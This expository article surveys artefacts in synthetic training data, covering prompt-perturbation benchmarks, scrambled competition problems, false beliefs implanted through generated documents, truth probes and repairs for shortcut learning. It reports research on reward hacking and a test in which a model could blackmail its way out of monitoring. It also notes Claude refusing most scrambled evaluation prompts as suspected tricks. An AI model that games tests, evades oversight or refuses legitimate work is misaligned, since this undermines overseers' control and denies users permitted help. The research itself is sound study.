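Gunasekar and colleagues also had a separate team write 50 problems unlike ordinary coding exercises, and GPT-4 graded the answers. They describe phi-1's score as significantly higher than StarCoder's, but the scores were 52% and 51%. GPT-4 gave credit for partly correct programs, so these scores are not directly comparable with HumanEval scores. Still, both results suggest that phi-1 was unusually good at the kinds of problem its exercises covered and ordinary at other kinds, as one would expect from training data with little diversity.

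### Better-matched models

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, the next model in the series. It was trained on phi-1's 7 billion tokens and about 20 billion tokens of new textbook-like text, and nearly four fifths of the total was generated. Two variants with the same architecture, phi-1.5-web-only and phi-1.5-web, were built to show what web data adds. Giving all three models the same altered prompts would test Gunasekar and colleagues' explanation much more directly, provided the tester allowed for differences in the amount of training text.

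Later methods of generating training text start from varied material to avoid uniform output. The phi-1.5 team used 20,000 topics and put samples of web text into their prompts. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) started each document from keywords drawn at random from CommonCrawl, a huge archive of web pages, but its prompts also asked for clear explanations, definitions and worked examples. These methods vary the subject much more than the style. Clean textbook prose on 20,000 topics still contains few spelling mistakes, so a network trained on it could miss this nuisance variation however broad its knowledge.

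However, Phi-4-mini, a recent member of the phi family, does not seem especially fragile. Microsoft trained it on filtered web text and a large amount of synthetic data. Romanou and colleagues tested it along with several other small models. The table shows the points of accuracy lost to the most damaging change of each type, averaged over three multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context |
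|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.5 | 16.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0 | 10.6 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 8B | 2.8 | 17.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 15.2 | 5.2 |

Phi-4-mini's performance fell the least with padding, and its drop with typos was in the middle of the group. This is only weak evidence that training on generated text does no harm, because the models differ in many ways and the developers of the others may also have used generated text. But it counts against the idea that a large share of generated training text always makes a language model unusually sensitive to spelling.

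### Changing text without changing the answer

A picture can still show the same thing after a little noise is added to every pixel, but changing one word in a question can reverse its meaning.

| Change | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "trian" for "train" | The error falls in a formula, a number or a word such as "not" |
| Rewording | "How many are left?" becomes "What number remains?" | The new version is easier, or slightly different in meaning |
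| Reformatting | Extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks | The model answers in a form that the scoring program cannot read |
| New names | "Maria" becomes "Tomasz" | A later "she" no longer refers to anyone |
| New numbers | "12 pencils" becomes "37 pencils" | The right answer changes, and the arithmetic may be harder |

Brittlebench, a program by Romanou and colleagues, gives each word a 50% chance of a typing error but doesn't change equations. The few altered questions that lost necessary information had changes in an important phrase, such as a split "greater than" or a deleted "of" or "to" in a statement about quantities.

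Changing the numbers in a problem helps reveal memorised answers. A model that has seen a problem about 12 pencils many times may know the answer without working it out, but it cannot do this for 37 pencils. The tester needs a program to compute the new answer. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that a wrong answer could then come from either faulty reasoning or an arithmetic slip. To address this, the tester can choose numbers that need calculations of the same length as the original, or give the model the new calculation separately, without the story.

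Long answers need different scoring. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, a study of summaries, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing whole answers can hide the most serious errors. For example, a typing error in the prompt might leave nine of a summary's ten sentences unchanged but alter the dose of a medicine in the tenth. If the changed sentence gets a similarity of 0.8 and the rest get 1, the average is still 0.98. Li and colleagues split both answers into segments at the punctuation, match the segments and give most weight to those that moved furthest. They use this comparison in a training method, but it can also show a tester where an answer changed. Doses and names still need an exact check, because a language model can give two sentences with different doses a high similarity score.

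### How much variation comes from wording

Brittlebench's split of the variance between questions and wording has a simple formula. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

E_P[Y | D] is the share of versions of question D that the model gets right, so its variance is the part of the total variance due to differences between questions. The last term is the part due to wording. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as this last term divided by the total variance.

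A model might always get 40 of 100 questions right, always get 40 wrong, and get the other 20 right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 50%, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each unstable question has a variance of 0.25, and these questions make up a fifth of the test, so wording contributes 0.05 and brittleness is 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%.

A better model can have a worse brittleness score. If a model always gets 95 questions right and gets the other 5 right in half of their versions, wording contributes only 0.0125 to the variance, a quarter as much as before. But the total variance is now 0.975 × 0.025 = 0.0244, so brittleness is 51%. The score should therefore be read together with accuracy. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, which also had less variance in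 total. On two of the six tests, MMLU and GPQA, it accounted for more than half. They think many models now know the material in these tests about equally well and differ mostly in their sensitivity to wording.

The effects were large enough that a single perturbation changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Combining two perturbations lowered Qwen 3 8B's MMLU score by up to about 45%, and the result depended on their order. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but barely more robust, reducing its average drop under three word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

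GPT-5's results show why it helps to look at each change separately. It lost between 3.6 and 5.7 points under ten very different changes, but almost nothing when the padding came before and after the question. One of the ten was a harmless change that put spaces around punctuation marks, and no other model in the main comparison lost more than 1.1 points under it. Such similar losses are hard to explain by what each change did to the text. Each version was run only once, so the losses could be due to chance, and repeating the unaltered test would help to find out.

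### When a model copies the damage

The worst failures in Brittlebench were on HumanEval, where changes to words in the prompts made performance collapse almost completely. The models had copied the damage into their programs. For instance, after Brittlebench split some of the words in a prompt, one program contained the line "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The intended calculation correctly subtracts the whole part of a number to leave the fraction, but Python cannot run it with spaces inside the names.

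The model evidently still understood the problem and had not lost a cue it relied on, so this failure is not evidence of a shortcut. Copying names exactly is normally correct when continuing someone else's program. If the split also fell in the function's opening line, which the model has to continue, the program was broken before the model added anything.

A tester can check for this by removing the stray spaces from the output and running the tests again. If most programs then pass, the fall in accuracy came from copying the spaces. The tester can also alter the English description but not the code.

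Some of the multiple-choice results probably have a similar cause. Padding the prompt with five quotation marks at each end lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, and from 33.1% to 10.7% when the prompt also included a few solved examples. Most of these questions have four or five options, so guessing would score above 20%. A model that scores 10.7% must often be failing to give a readable answer, and Brittlebench counts only a letter in the required form. The share of unreadable answers should therefore appear next to the accuracy.

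### Scrambled competition problems

Golikov and colleagues altered text far more heavily. They rewrote the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, in 13 ways that a program can exactly reverse. In nearly every case they told the model how to undo the change.

- **Substitutions.** They inserted "not not" before numbers and adjectives, replaced words with their opposites, or wrapped words in meaningless symbols. The prompt defined each replacement.
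- **Mixed problems.** They interleaved two problems by line, word or character and asked for the answer to one of them.
- **Reversals.** They reversed the order of the sentences, the order of the words, or the letters within each word.
- **Grids.** They wrote the problem along a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth across rows or columns.

They tested eight models and counted an answer as wrong if it had not finished within 32,000 tokens. The average falls in accuracy that they report in the text are:

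| Model | Average fall |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude refused most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols, so its score does not measure its mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat these prompts as attempts to trick it. Qwen and Nemotron tried the problems and got them wrong, so two models with almost the same average failed for different reasons.

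Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to the standard format of mathematical text. If so, the format would be something like an artefact. But the scrambled problems are also harder to read, because scrambling breaks common words into unfamiliar tokens. All the models performed fairly well on the substitutions, which leave most words whole, while Qwen and another open model scored 0% on problems interleaved by character.

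The back-and-forth grids also suggest that the models had difficulty reading the text. Both grids contain the same problem, written along the rows in one and along the columns in the other. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% with rows and 65% with columns, and Qwen scored 16% and about 1%. To read down a column, a model has to find characters that are far apart in its input. The loss of a competition problem's familiar look would not clearly explain, alone, why the models did so much worse with columns than with rows.

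Asking the model to write out the original problem without solving it would be a simple control to separate the two explanations. If it can't, the failure is in reading. If it can but then solves fewer problems than usual, the failure has another cause, perhaps the length of its own working. Nemotron wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems and got none right, so many of its attempts must have reached the limit or come close to it.

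Golikov and colleagues isolated the effect of long working by giving models several ordinary, unscrambled problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. Every open model they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. In the models whose attention they measured, the middle and later layers directed 10% to 16.5% of it to the earlier problems while solving the last. The results show that a model can fail on a long task even when the text is normal, but they don't prove that the misplaced attention caused the errors.

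A high score also doesn't rule out memorisation. Each change is reversible, so a model that decodes the text recovers the original problem and can still use a memorised answer. GPT-5.4's small drop in score therefore shows that it can read scrambled text, but is weak evidence about whether it had seen these problems before. Changing the numbers in the problems would test that better.

### False beliefs from generated documents

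Training on generated text can teach a model a false answer that is hard to dislodge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught language models false facts, one of which was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. They then further trained (fine-tuned) Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

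Three tests measured how well 24 false beliefs that a language model had learned survived a challenge. In the first, the prompt warned the model that it had just learned something false and told it to answer from common sense. In the second, the model had to find the errors in a text that stated the false claim. In the third, another language model argued against the belief for four turns.

Most beliefs persisted, and the model sometimes argued that its opponent should adopt them. False claims about recent events and plausible technical details held up well, but some that contradicted basic science did not. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. Slocum and colleagues also put false claims in the prompt of a model that had not been trained on them, and the model often abandoned them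 when challenged. Longer reasoning made little difference in tests on Qwen3-32B with up to 1,200 tokens of thinking. The model's reasoning sometimes included the usual advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

A language model can learn a systematic error from generated text and repeat it as consistently as a fact. A tester who checks only whether answers stay the same under rewording and pressure would rate such a model highly, because stability shows only that an answer doesn't depend on how the question is worded.

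To test which properties of the documents mattered, Slocum and colleagues began with poor ones that contradicted each other, stated the claim vaguely and contained obvious signs of automatic writing, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise one property at a time. Making the documents consistent and the claim more direct strengthened the belief considerably. Making them realistic mattered much less, and replacing invented experts with famous ones had no strong effect. Visible traces of a generator therefore do not stop a model from learning the text's content, much as the hard edges in Hu and colleagues' pasted faces did not stop a network from learning to recognise people.

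Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. This had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions about the false fact, but a large effect on its answers to indirect ones, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Testing a model only with rewordings of one question would have missed the difference.

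### A belief that later training ignored

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that a belief can pass all these challenges and still fail to have the expected effect. They studied reward hacking, in which a model passes the tests for a task without doing the task. Earlier research had found that models rewarded for this in training can also start to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving people. Telling the model in a prompt that hacking is acceptable during training can prevent this spread. Jose and Stastny asked whether an implanted belief could do the same.

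Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 generated documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then expressed this view and continued to do so under hostile prompts and in debate. The researchers next trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests that it could pass by cheating.

The belief did not protect the model. On a combined measure of bad behaviour, the four training runs with the implanted belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without it scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the belief made no difference, the probability that all four runs with it would score worse than all five without it would be 1/126, or 0.008, because there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. The documents had already made the model somewhat worse before the coding problems, mainly in one test where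 it could use blackmail to avoid being monitored. The difference between the groups remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

In a second experiment, documents did influence later training. Jose and Stastny generated about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After training on these documents and then on the same coding problems, the model cited consequences much more often to justify its ethical judgements. Training on the coding problems alone had no such effect.

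Jose and Stastny suggest that generated documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and other bad behaviour that a model learns from ordinary text. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also differed in subject and number of documents, and used only one model and one set of coding problems. A firmer lesson for testing is that challenging a model with different prompts measures its current responses, and in this case did not predict how the model would change with more training.

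### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can affect it even when the input is unrelated to that subject. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues compared the internal activity of models before and after such training, using the first few tokens of unrelated text. The difference contained readable traces of the training subject. When they added this difference to the model's activity as it generated text, the output resembled the fine-tuning data. Mixing other data into the training weakened the traces.

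Unrelated text works as a negative control here, because a model that has learned one fact about cakes should not react differently to a sentence about something else. Slocum and colleagues saw the same problem in their models' answers, which brought up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions unless the researchers took precautions. They mixed in web pages and started each generated document with a special tag, which the model saw but did not learn to produce.

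Mixing in other data does not remove every side effect. Jose and Stastny tried several proportions of generated and ordinary text, and none reduced the bad behaviour that appeared before the coding problems. The beliefs that Slocum and colleagues trained into models held up although half of the training documents were ordinary web pages, so weak traces do not reliably indicate a weak belief.

### Probes that recognise generated text

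A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, for example to judge whether the model treats a statement as true. Like any classifier, it can learn an artefact of its training examples.

Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the implanted facts. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes mostly classified the false fact as true and the real one as false, so the model's internal activity matched its answers.

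They then tried to build a probe that could tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They used generated documents to teach Llama 3.1 8B 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probe caught most of the false facts, but missed every one about events after the model's original training ended and three of the five about earlier events.

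The 20 implanted true facts were an important control because, without them, any trace of the generated documents would be a sign of falsehood, as in the factory that used generated pictures only for cracked parts. When Slocum and colleagues left the true facts out, the probe was better at identifying the false claims about earlier events. At least some of this improvement probably came from detecting how the model had learned a claim rather than whether the model believed it.

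Slocum and colleagues also found that the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and that one of the features the probe used responded to how normal a text seemed. They suspect that the probe exploited this quirk, which may have survived despite the control. They warn that a probe's ability to separate implanted facts from others does not show that the model disbelieves the implanted ones.

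The same risk arises whenever someone trains a probe on generated examples. If a language model writes the dishonest statements and people write the honest ones, the probe can learn to recognise the writer. Using one model to write both kinds removes that cue, although the model may still use different stock phrases for each, as GPT-4 did when it wrote contradictions and entailments. Testing on a new subject, as Slocum and colleagues did, checks whether the probe works beyond its training topics, but not whether it works on beliefs that a model acquired in some other way. A more direct check is to remove the suspect words from the statements while keeping their meaning.

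## Removing the reliance and testing again

Once a test shows that a model relies on an artefact, the developer can change the generator, the training set, the training objective or the trained model. Each repair requires different knowledge about the artefact.

| Where the repair acts | Example | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Add sensor noise to rendered scans | What the generator leaves out, and how much of it real data contains |
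| Generator | Randomise colours, lighting and camera position | Which properties vary in reality, and roughly how widely |
| Training set | Repaint pictures in random styles | That the artefact is in texture or colour and the real evidence is not |
| Training objective | Penalise sensitivity to part of the picture | Where the artefact is |
| Trained model | Retrain the last layer on balanced examples | Which examples contain the artefact |

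### Adding measured noise to the generator

Le and colleagues repaired their captcha generator by exaggerating its distortions. If the missing variation comes from a sensor, a developer can measure it instead. Osvaldová, Gajdošech and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancement of 3D Camera Synthetic Training Data with Noise Models*, did this for three cameras that record the distance to each point in a scene. They repeatedly scanned a flat white card at different distances and angles. They estimated the noise across the picture from how ragged the card's edges looked in the scans, and the noise in depth from how bumpy its surface looked. They then fitted formulas that predict both from distance and angle.

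To test the formulas, Osvaldová and colleagues trained networks to pick out an armadillo figurine, using 180 rendered scans and 10 real ones. They multiplied the predicted noise by a factor M before adding it to the rendered scans, so M = 0 means no noise and M = 1 means the measured amount. On 25 real test scans, the network trained with M = 1.25 performed best. They suggest that the extra noise substituted for kinds of noise they had not modelled.

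Too little and too much noise caused different errors. The network trained without noise mistook rough surfaces in a distant scan for the figurine, while networks trained with M of 1.5 or more lost fine detail in close scans. The exact optimum is less certain, because the worst result came at M = 1.75 and a second peak at M = 2. Such uneven results on 25 scans suggest that some of the variation was due to chance.

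### Randomising the generator

In domain randomisation, the developer varies the simulator so widely that the real world looks like one more variation, so no such measurements are needed. Earlier researchers had randomised physical properties such as friction. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to pictures. Its networks learned to locate an object on a table from rendered pictures alone. Each picture had a new camera position, new lights, up to ten irrelevant objects, and random flat colours, gradients or checkerboards on every surface.

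The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 webcam pictures, and a robot using the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy got significantly worse with fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. The table shows the average error on real pictures when Tobin and colleagues left out one kind of variation.

| Training pictures | Object alone | With other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
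| Full method | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm | 2.4 cm |
| No added noise | 1.4 cm | 1.9 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm | 2.9 cm |
| No irrelevant objects | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm | 7.4 cm |

Leaving irrelevant objects out of the training pictures seriously hurt performance only when the test pictures contained them. Noise made almost no difference, unlike in the armadillo scans, perhaps because finding a solid object in a webcam picture depends less on fine detail.

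Robotics results also suggest that the most useful variation depends on the task. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models entirely in simulation to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, then ran more than 10,000 real-world trials with them. Varying the camera position and table height in simulation helped more than varying backgrounds or lighting, and changing the settings at every simulation step worked better than once per attempt.

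In *VLK* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot, varying the lighting during training helped more than varying the camera position. The robot completed its walks in 41% of simulated tests when trained without visual variation, 48% with varied camera positions, 87% with varied lighting and 90% with both. Camera position mattered more in Jin and colleagues' study, perhaps because a robot arm needs an object's exact position to grasp it.

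More variation does not always help. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best model's success at placing a banana on a plate rose from 10% to 50% as the spread of training positions grew to 20 cm, then fell to 40% at 30 cm. Each setting had only ten trials, so the fall represents one more failure and is weak evidence of harm. Randomisation also can't make up for a simulator whose equations are wrong. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for which randomising the physics was not enough, and engineers also had to improve the model of its motors.

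### Repainting the training pictures

A developer who cannot change the generator can edit the training set, for example by matching file formats, mixing in photographs or rebalancing groups as UNMASK did. Siedel and colleagues used style transfer, which keeps the layout of a picture but gives it the textures and colours of a painting. If c is the picture's internal features in an image network and s is the painting's, the method computes

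σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of each type of feature. A second network turns the result back into a picture.

Combining generated pictures, style transfer and random edits gave 93.54% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10, 74.9% on corrupted CIFAR-100 and 50.86% on corrupted TinyImageNet (50.15% in the paper's results table). NoisyMix, the previous leading method, scored 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% after the same length of training. Some of the TinyImageNet improvement may come from the generator's training on ImageNet.

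Style transfer seems to reduce reliance on texture in general, although Siedel and colleagues think it works by replacing the generator's flawed textures. If those textures were the main problem, style transfer should help most when the training set includes generated pictures. On corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, it added 13.4 points without generated pictures (from 48.8% to 62.3%) and 11.7 with them (from 52.0% to 63.7%). The best settings for CIFAR do support their explanation, because they repainted a larger share of the generated pictures than of the originals. The CIFAR-100 scores don't show whether style transfer removed reliance on any particular generator trace.

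Realism was a poor predictor of which pictures would help. On CIFAR-100, robustness peaked when the researchers applied style transfer to half of the generated pictures, even though this increased their distance from real pictures from 3.3 to 13.1 on a standard measure. Style transfer also made each training pass take about 2.7 times as long.

### Penalising sensitivity in the wrong place

A program that makes or edits a training picture can record which pixels it changed. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use this record to teach a network where not to look. In one version, an image generator changes the background of a photograph but leaves the main object alone:

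1. Compare the original and edited pictures pixel by pixel, and choose a threshold automatically.
2. Make a mask M that is 0 where the difference exceeds the threshold and 1 elsewhere.
3. Compute the gradient of the correct class's score, f_y, with respect to the edited picture x̃.
4. Penalise the part of the gradient that falls on edited pixels.

The penalty and the total loss are

L_PG = ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f_y(x̃)‖²

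L_total = L_cls + α L_PG

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, L_cls is the usual classification loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier two-feature example, the gradient was (1, 1000). If the mask marked the artefact, the penalty would be 1000², or a million, and training could lower it by reducing the artefact's weight.

Another version uses pictures made by pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another. M is then 1 where the pixels come from photograph A and 0 where they come from B, and the penalty becomes

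L_PG = ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f_A(x̃) + M ⊙ ∇f_B(x̃)‖²

This discourages the score for each photograph's class from depending on pixels that came from the other photograph.

| Training | CUB (200 bird species) | iWildCam (wild animals) | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 70.8% | 75.0% | 62.2% |
| With generated edits | 71.7% | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| With generated edits and the penalty | 72.0% | 84.4% | 80.7% |

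The penalty helped most on Waterbirds, where the background is a deliberate shortcut. Nagano and colleagues also checked whether the location of the penalty mattered, using the pasted pictures and a test of how well a network locates birds. The score was 62.3% without a penalty and 65.1% with the correct mask, but only 60.5% with a random mask and 61.1% with a penalty on the whole picture. The mask does not have to be exact, since enlarging or shrinking the unpenalised area by 30% lowered classification accuracy by less than 1 point.

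The method probably protects less well against faint traces. An editing program that passes the whole picture through an autoencoder also alters the bird slightly. Those changes may fall below the threshold, so the network could still use any trace there. The gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes, so a completely different background could change the answer even when the penalty is low.

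### Repairing a trained model

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five methods that start from a network that has already learned a shortcut. Most of the training sets had 800 pictures. In the harder versions, an irrelevant feature matched the label in 98% of pictures, leaving eight exceptions in each class.

The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group for two of these harder versions. A group is one combination of label and irrelevant feature. In Squares, the network must judge the brightness of a small square, and the background brightness is the shortcut. In the tissue slides, it must detect cancer, and a colour cast that differs between hospitals is the shortcut.

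| Method | What it does | What it needs | Squares | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | Group labels for some examples | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high losses | Group labels for all examples | 50.3% | 53.9% |
| P-ClArC | Removes one direction from the network's internal activity | Examples with and without the artefact | 37.3% | 62.6% |
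| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | Examples with and without the artefact | 53.6% | 68.7% |
| CFKD | Adds edited pictures that reveal the shortcut | An expert to judge the edits | 88.3% | 45.9% |

P-ClArC replaces the internal activity a with a − v(v·(a − z)), where v is the artefact's direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activity for examples without the artefact. If the real evidence partly lies along v, this replacement removes some of it too.

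CFKD makes small edits to pictures that change the network's answer, and an expert judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. CFKD had the best average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests, but its "expert" was another network trained on balanced data, which a developer might not have. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training pictures that the network usually already classified perfectly. On an easier version of the tissue slides, CFKD lowered the worst group's accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

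Delzer and Bender chose the settings for most methods using validation sets with only two pictures in each rare group. Accuracy on a rare group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so luck must have influenced which settings they chose.

They also tried to find the groups automatically with SpRAy, a program that sorts pictures by which parts influenced the network's answer. A dataset built to study one shortcut can easily contain others, and SpRAy sometimes found a different pattern from the one they had planted. In the tissue slides it picked out a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and in photographs of celebrities it grouped people by background colour.

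### How removing one shortcut exposes another

When a model uses several shortcuts, one of them can cancel out another that points to the wrong answer. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses this with a linear model in which each feature votes for a label. A feature that agrees with the label in a share ρ of training examples has a vote of strength

s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Suppose the background matches the label 95% of the time, a watermark 90% and the bird itself 85%. Their votes are 2.9, 2.2 and 1.7. The table shows the total vote for the correct answer when the bird's vote is right, so a negative total means a mistake. To remove a shortcut, the developer trains on pictures in which that feature is random, which reduces its vote to zero.

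| Misleading feature | No repair | Background removed | Watermark removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | +2.5 | −0.5 | +4.7 | +1.7 |
| Background | +1.0 | +3.9 | −1.2 | +1.7 |
| Both | −3.4 | −0.5 | −1.2 | +1.7 |

Before the repair, the background outweighs a misleading watermark. After the developer removes the background's contribution, the watermark can outweigh the bird, even though the watermark's own contribution hasn't grown. The worst total still improves from −3.4 to −0.5, so the repair helps overall but harms one group.

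Alavi found a milder version of the same pattern with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after removing the background shortcut alone, to 85.8% after removing the watermark shortcut alone, and to 98.2% after removing both.

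The effect was much larger in small pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. After Alavi removed four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading, so the repair had not taught the network to ignore shortcuts in general.

Faulty edits can also spoil a repair. Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the training pictures but kept the old label. When the repair covered only the background, this cut the worst group's accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. In another experiment, a generative editor rarely damaged the bird, but only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had switched the background between land and water. A developer should inspect a sample of edits for both kinds of error before training on them.

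### The retest

A repaired model needs at least four tests. The tester should run each one on the original and repaired models with the same examples, and set the pass marks before seeing the results.

1. **The original intervention.** Repeat the test that exposed the shortcut, at the same strengths and with the same negative control. The control should be the same kind of edit. For a test that swaps land for water, it could swap one lake for another. When Alavi used milder controls, such as slight colour changes, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 harmless edits as shortcuts. With controls of the same kind, it confirmed none.
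2. **A perturbation kept out of the repair.** Change the same artefact in a way that the model has not met in training, because a model can learn to handle one kind of edit without giving up the shortcut.
3. **A second suspected artefact.** Test it before and after the repair, and if possible test every combination of the two. The tester should measure changes in the model's scores as well as its answers, because other shortcuts can outvote the one under test. In three of five runs with eight shortcuts, a test that counted only changed answers found none of them.
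4. **Clean accuracy.** Use one test set that contains the artefact and another from a source that does not.

A successful repair may lower clean accuracy on the first of those test sets. In Alavi's experiment with four shortcuts, the original network scored 99.2% on ordinary test pictures but 0% on the worst group. The animals alone supported only about 73% accuracy, so a complete repair would lower the ordinary score by about 26 points. A fall on the test set without the artefact is more worrying, because the repair may have damaged the model's use of real evidence.

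Each group also needs enough examples. With 100 pictures and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way.

This made-up example compares two repairs to a classifier that tells horses from cows. Nearly all the horse photographs have a watermark in the bottom strip, and none of the cow photographs do. Repair A covers that strip with a grey band in half of the training pictures of each class. Repair B crops the strip off every training picture. The test pictures keep their full size.

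| Test | Before repair | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures with the original watermarks | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| Horses with a grey band over the watermark (original intervention) | 55% | 90% | 90% |
| Horses with grass in place of the watermark (kept out of both repairs) | 57% | 61% | 90% |
| Cows with a watermark added (kept out of both repairs) | 30% | 33% | 89% |
| Both animals on swapped backgrounds (second suspected artefact) | 88% | 88% | 76% |

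The original intervention gives both repairs the same score, and Repair A looks better on clean pictures. But Repair A's model has learned to use the animal only when a grey band is present. Without the band, it still labels pictures with a watermark as horses and pictures without one as cows, so it fails both tests that were not used in the repair.

Repair B removes the model's reliance on the watermark. Clean accuracy falls by 5 points because the model can no longer use the watermark on the test pictures. The repaired model also loses 15 points when the backgrounds change, compared with 8 before the repair, so the background now affects more of its answers. The developer should vary the backgrounds in the training set as well, then repeat all the tests, including the watermark tests.
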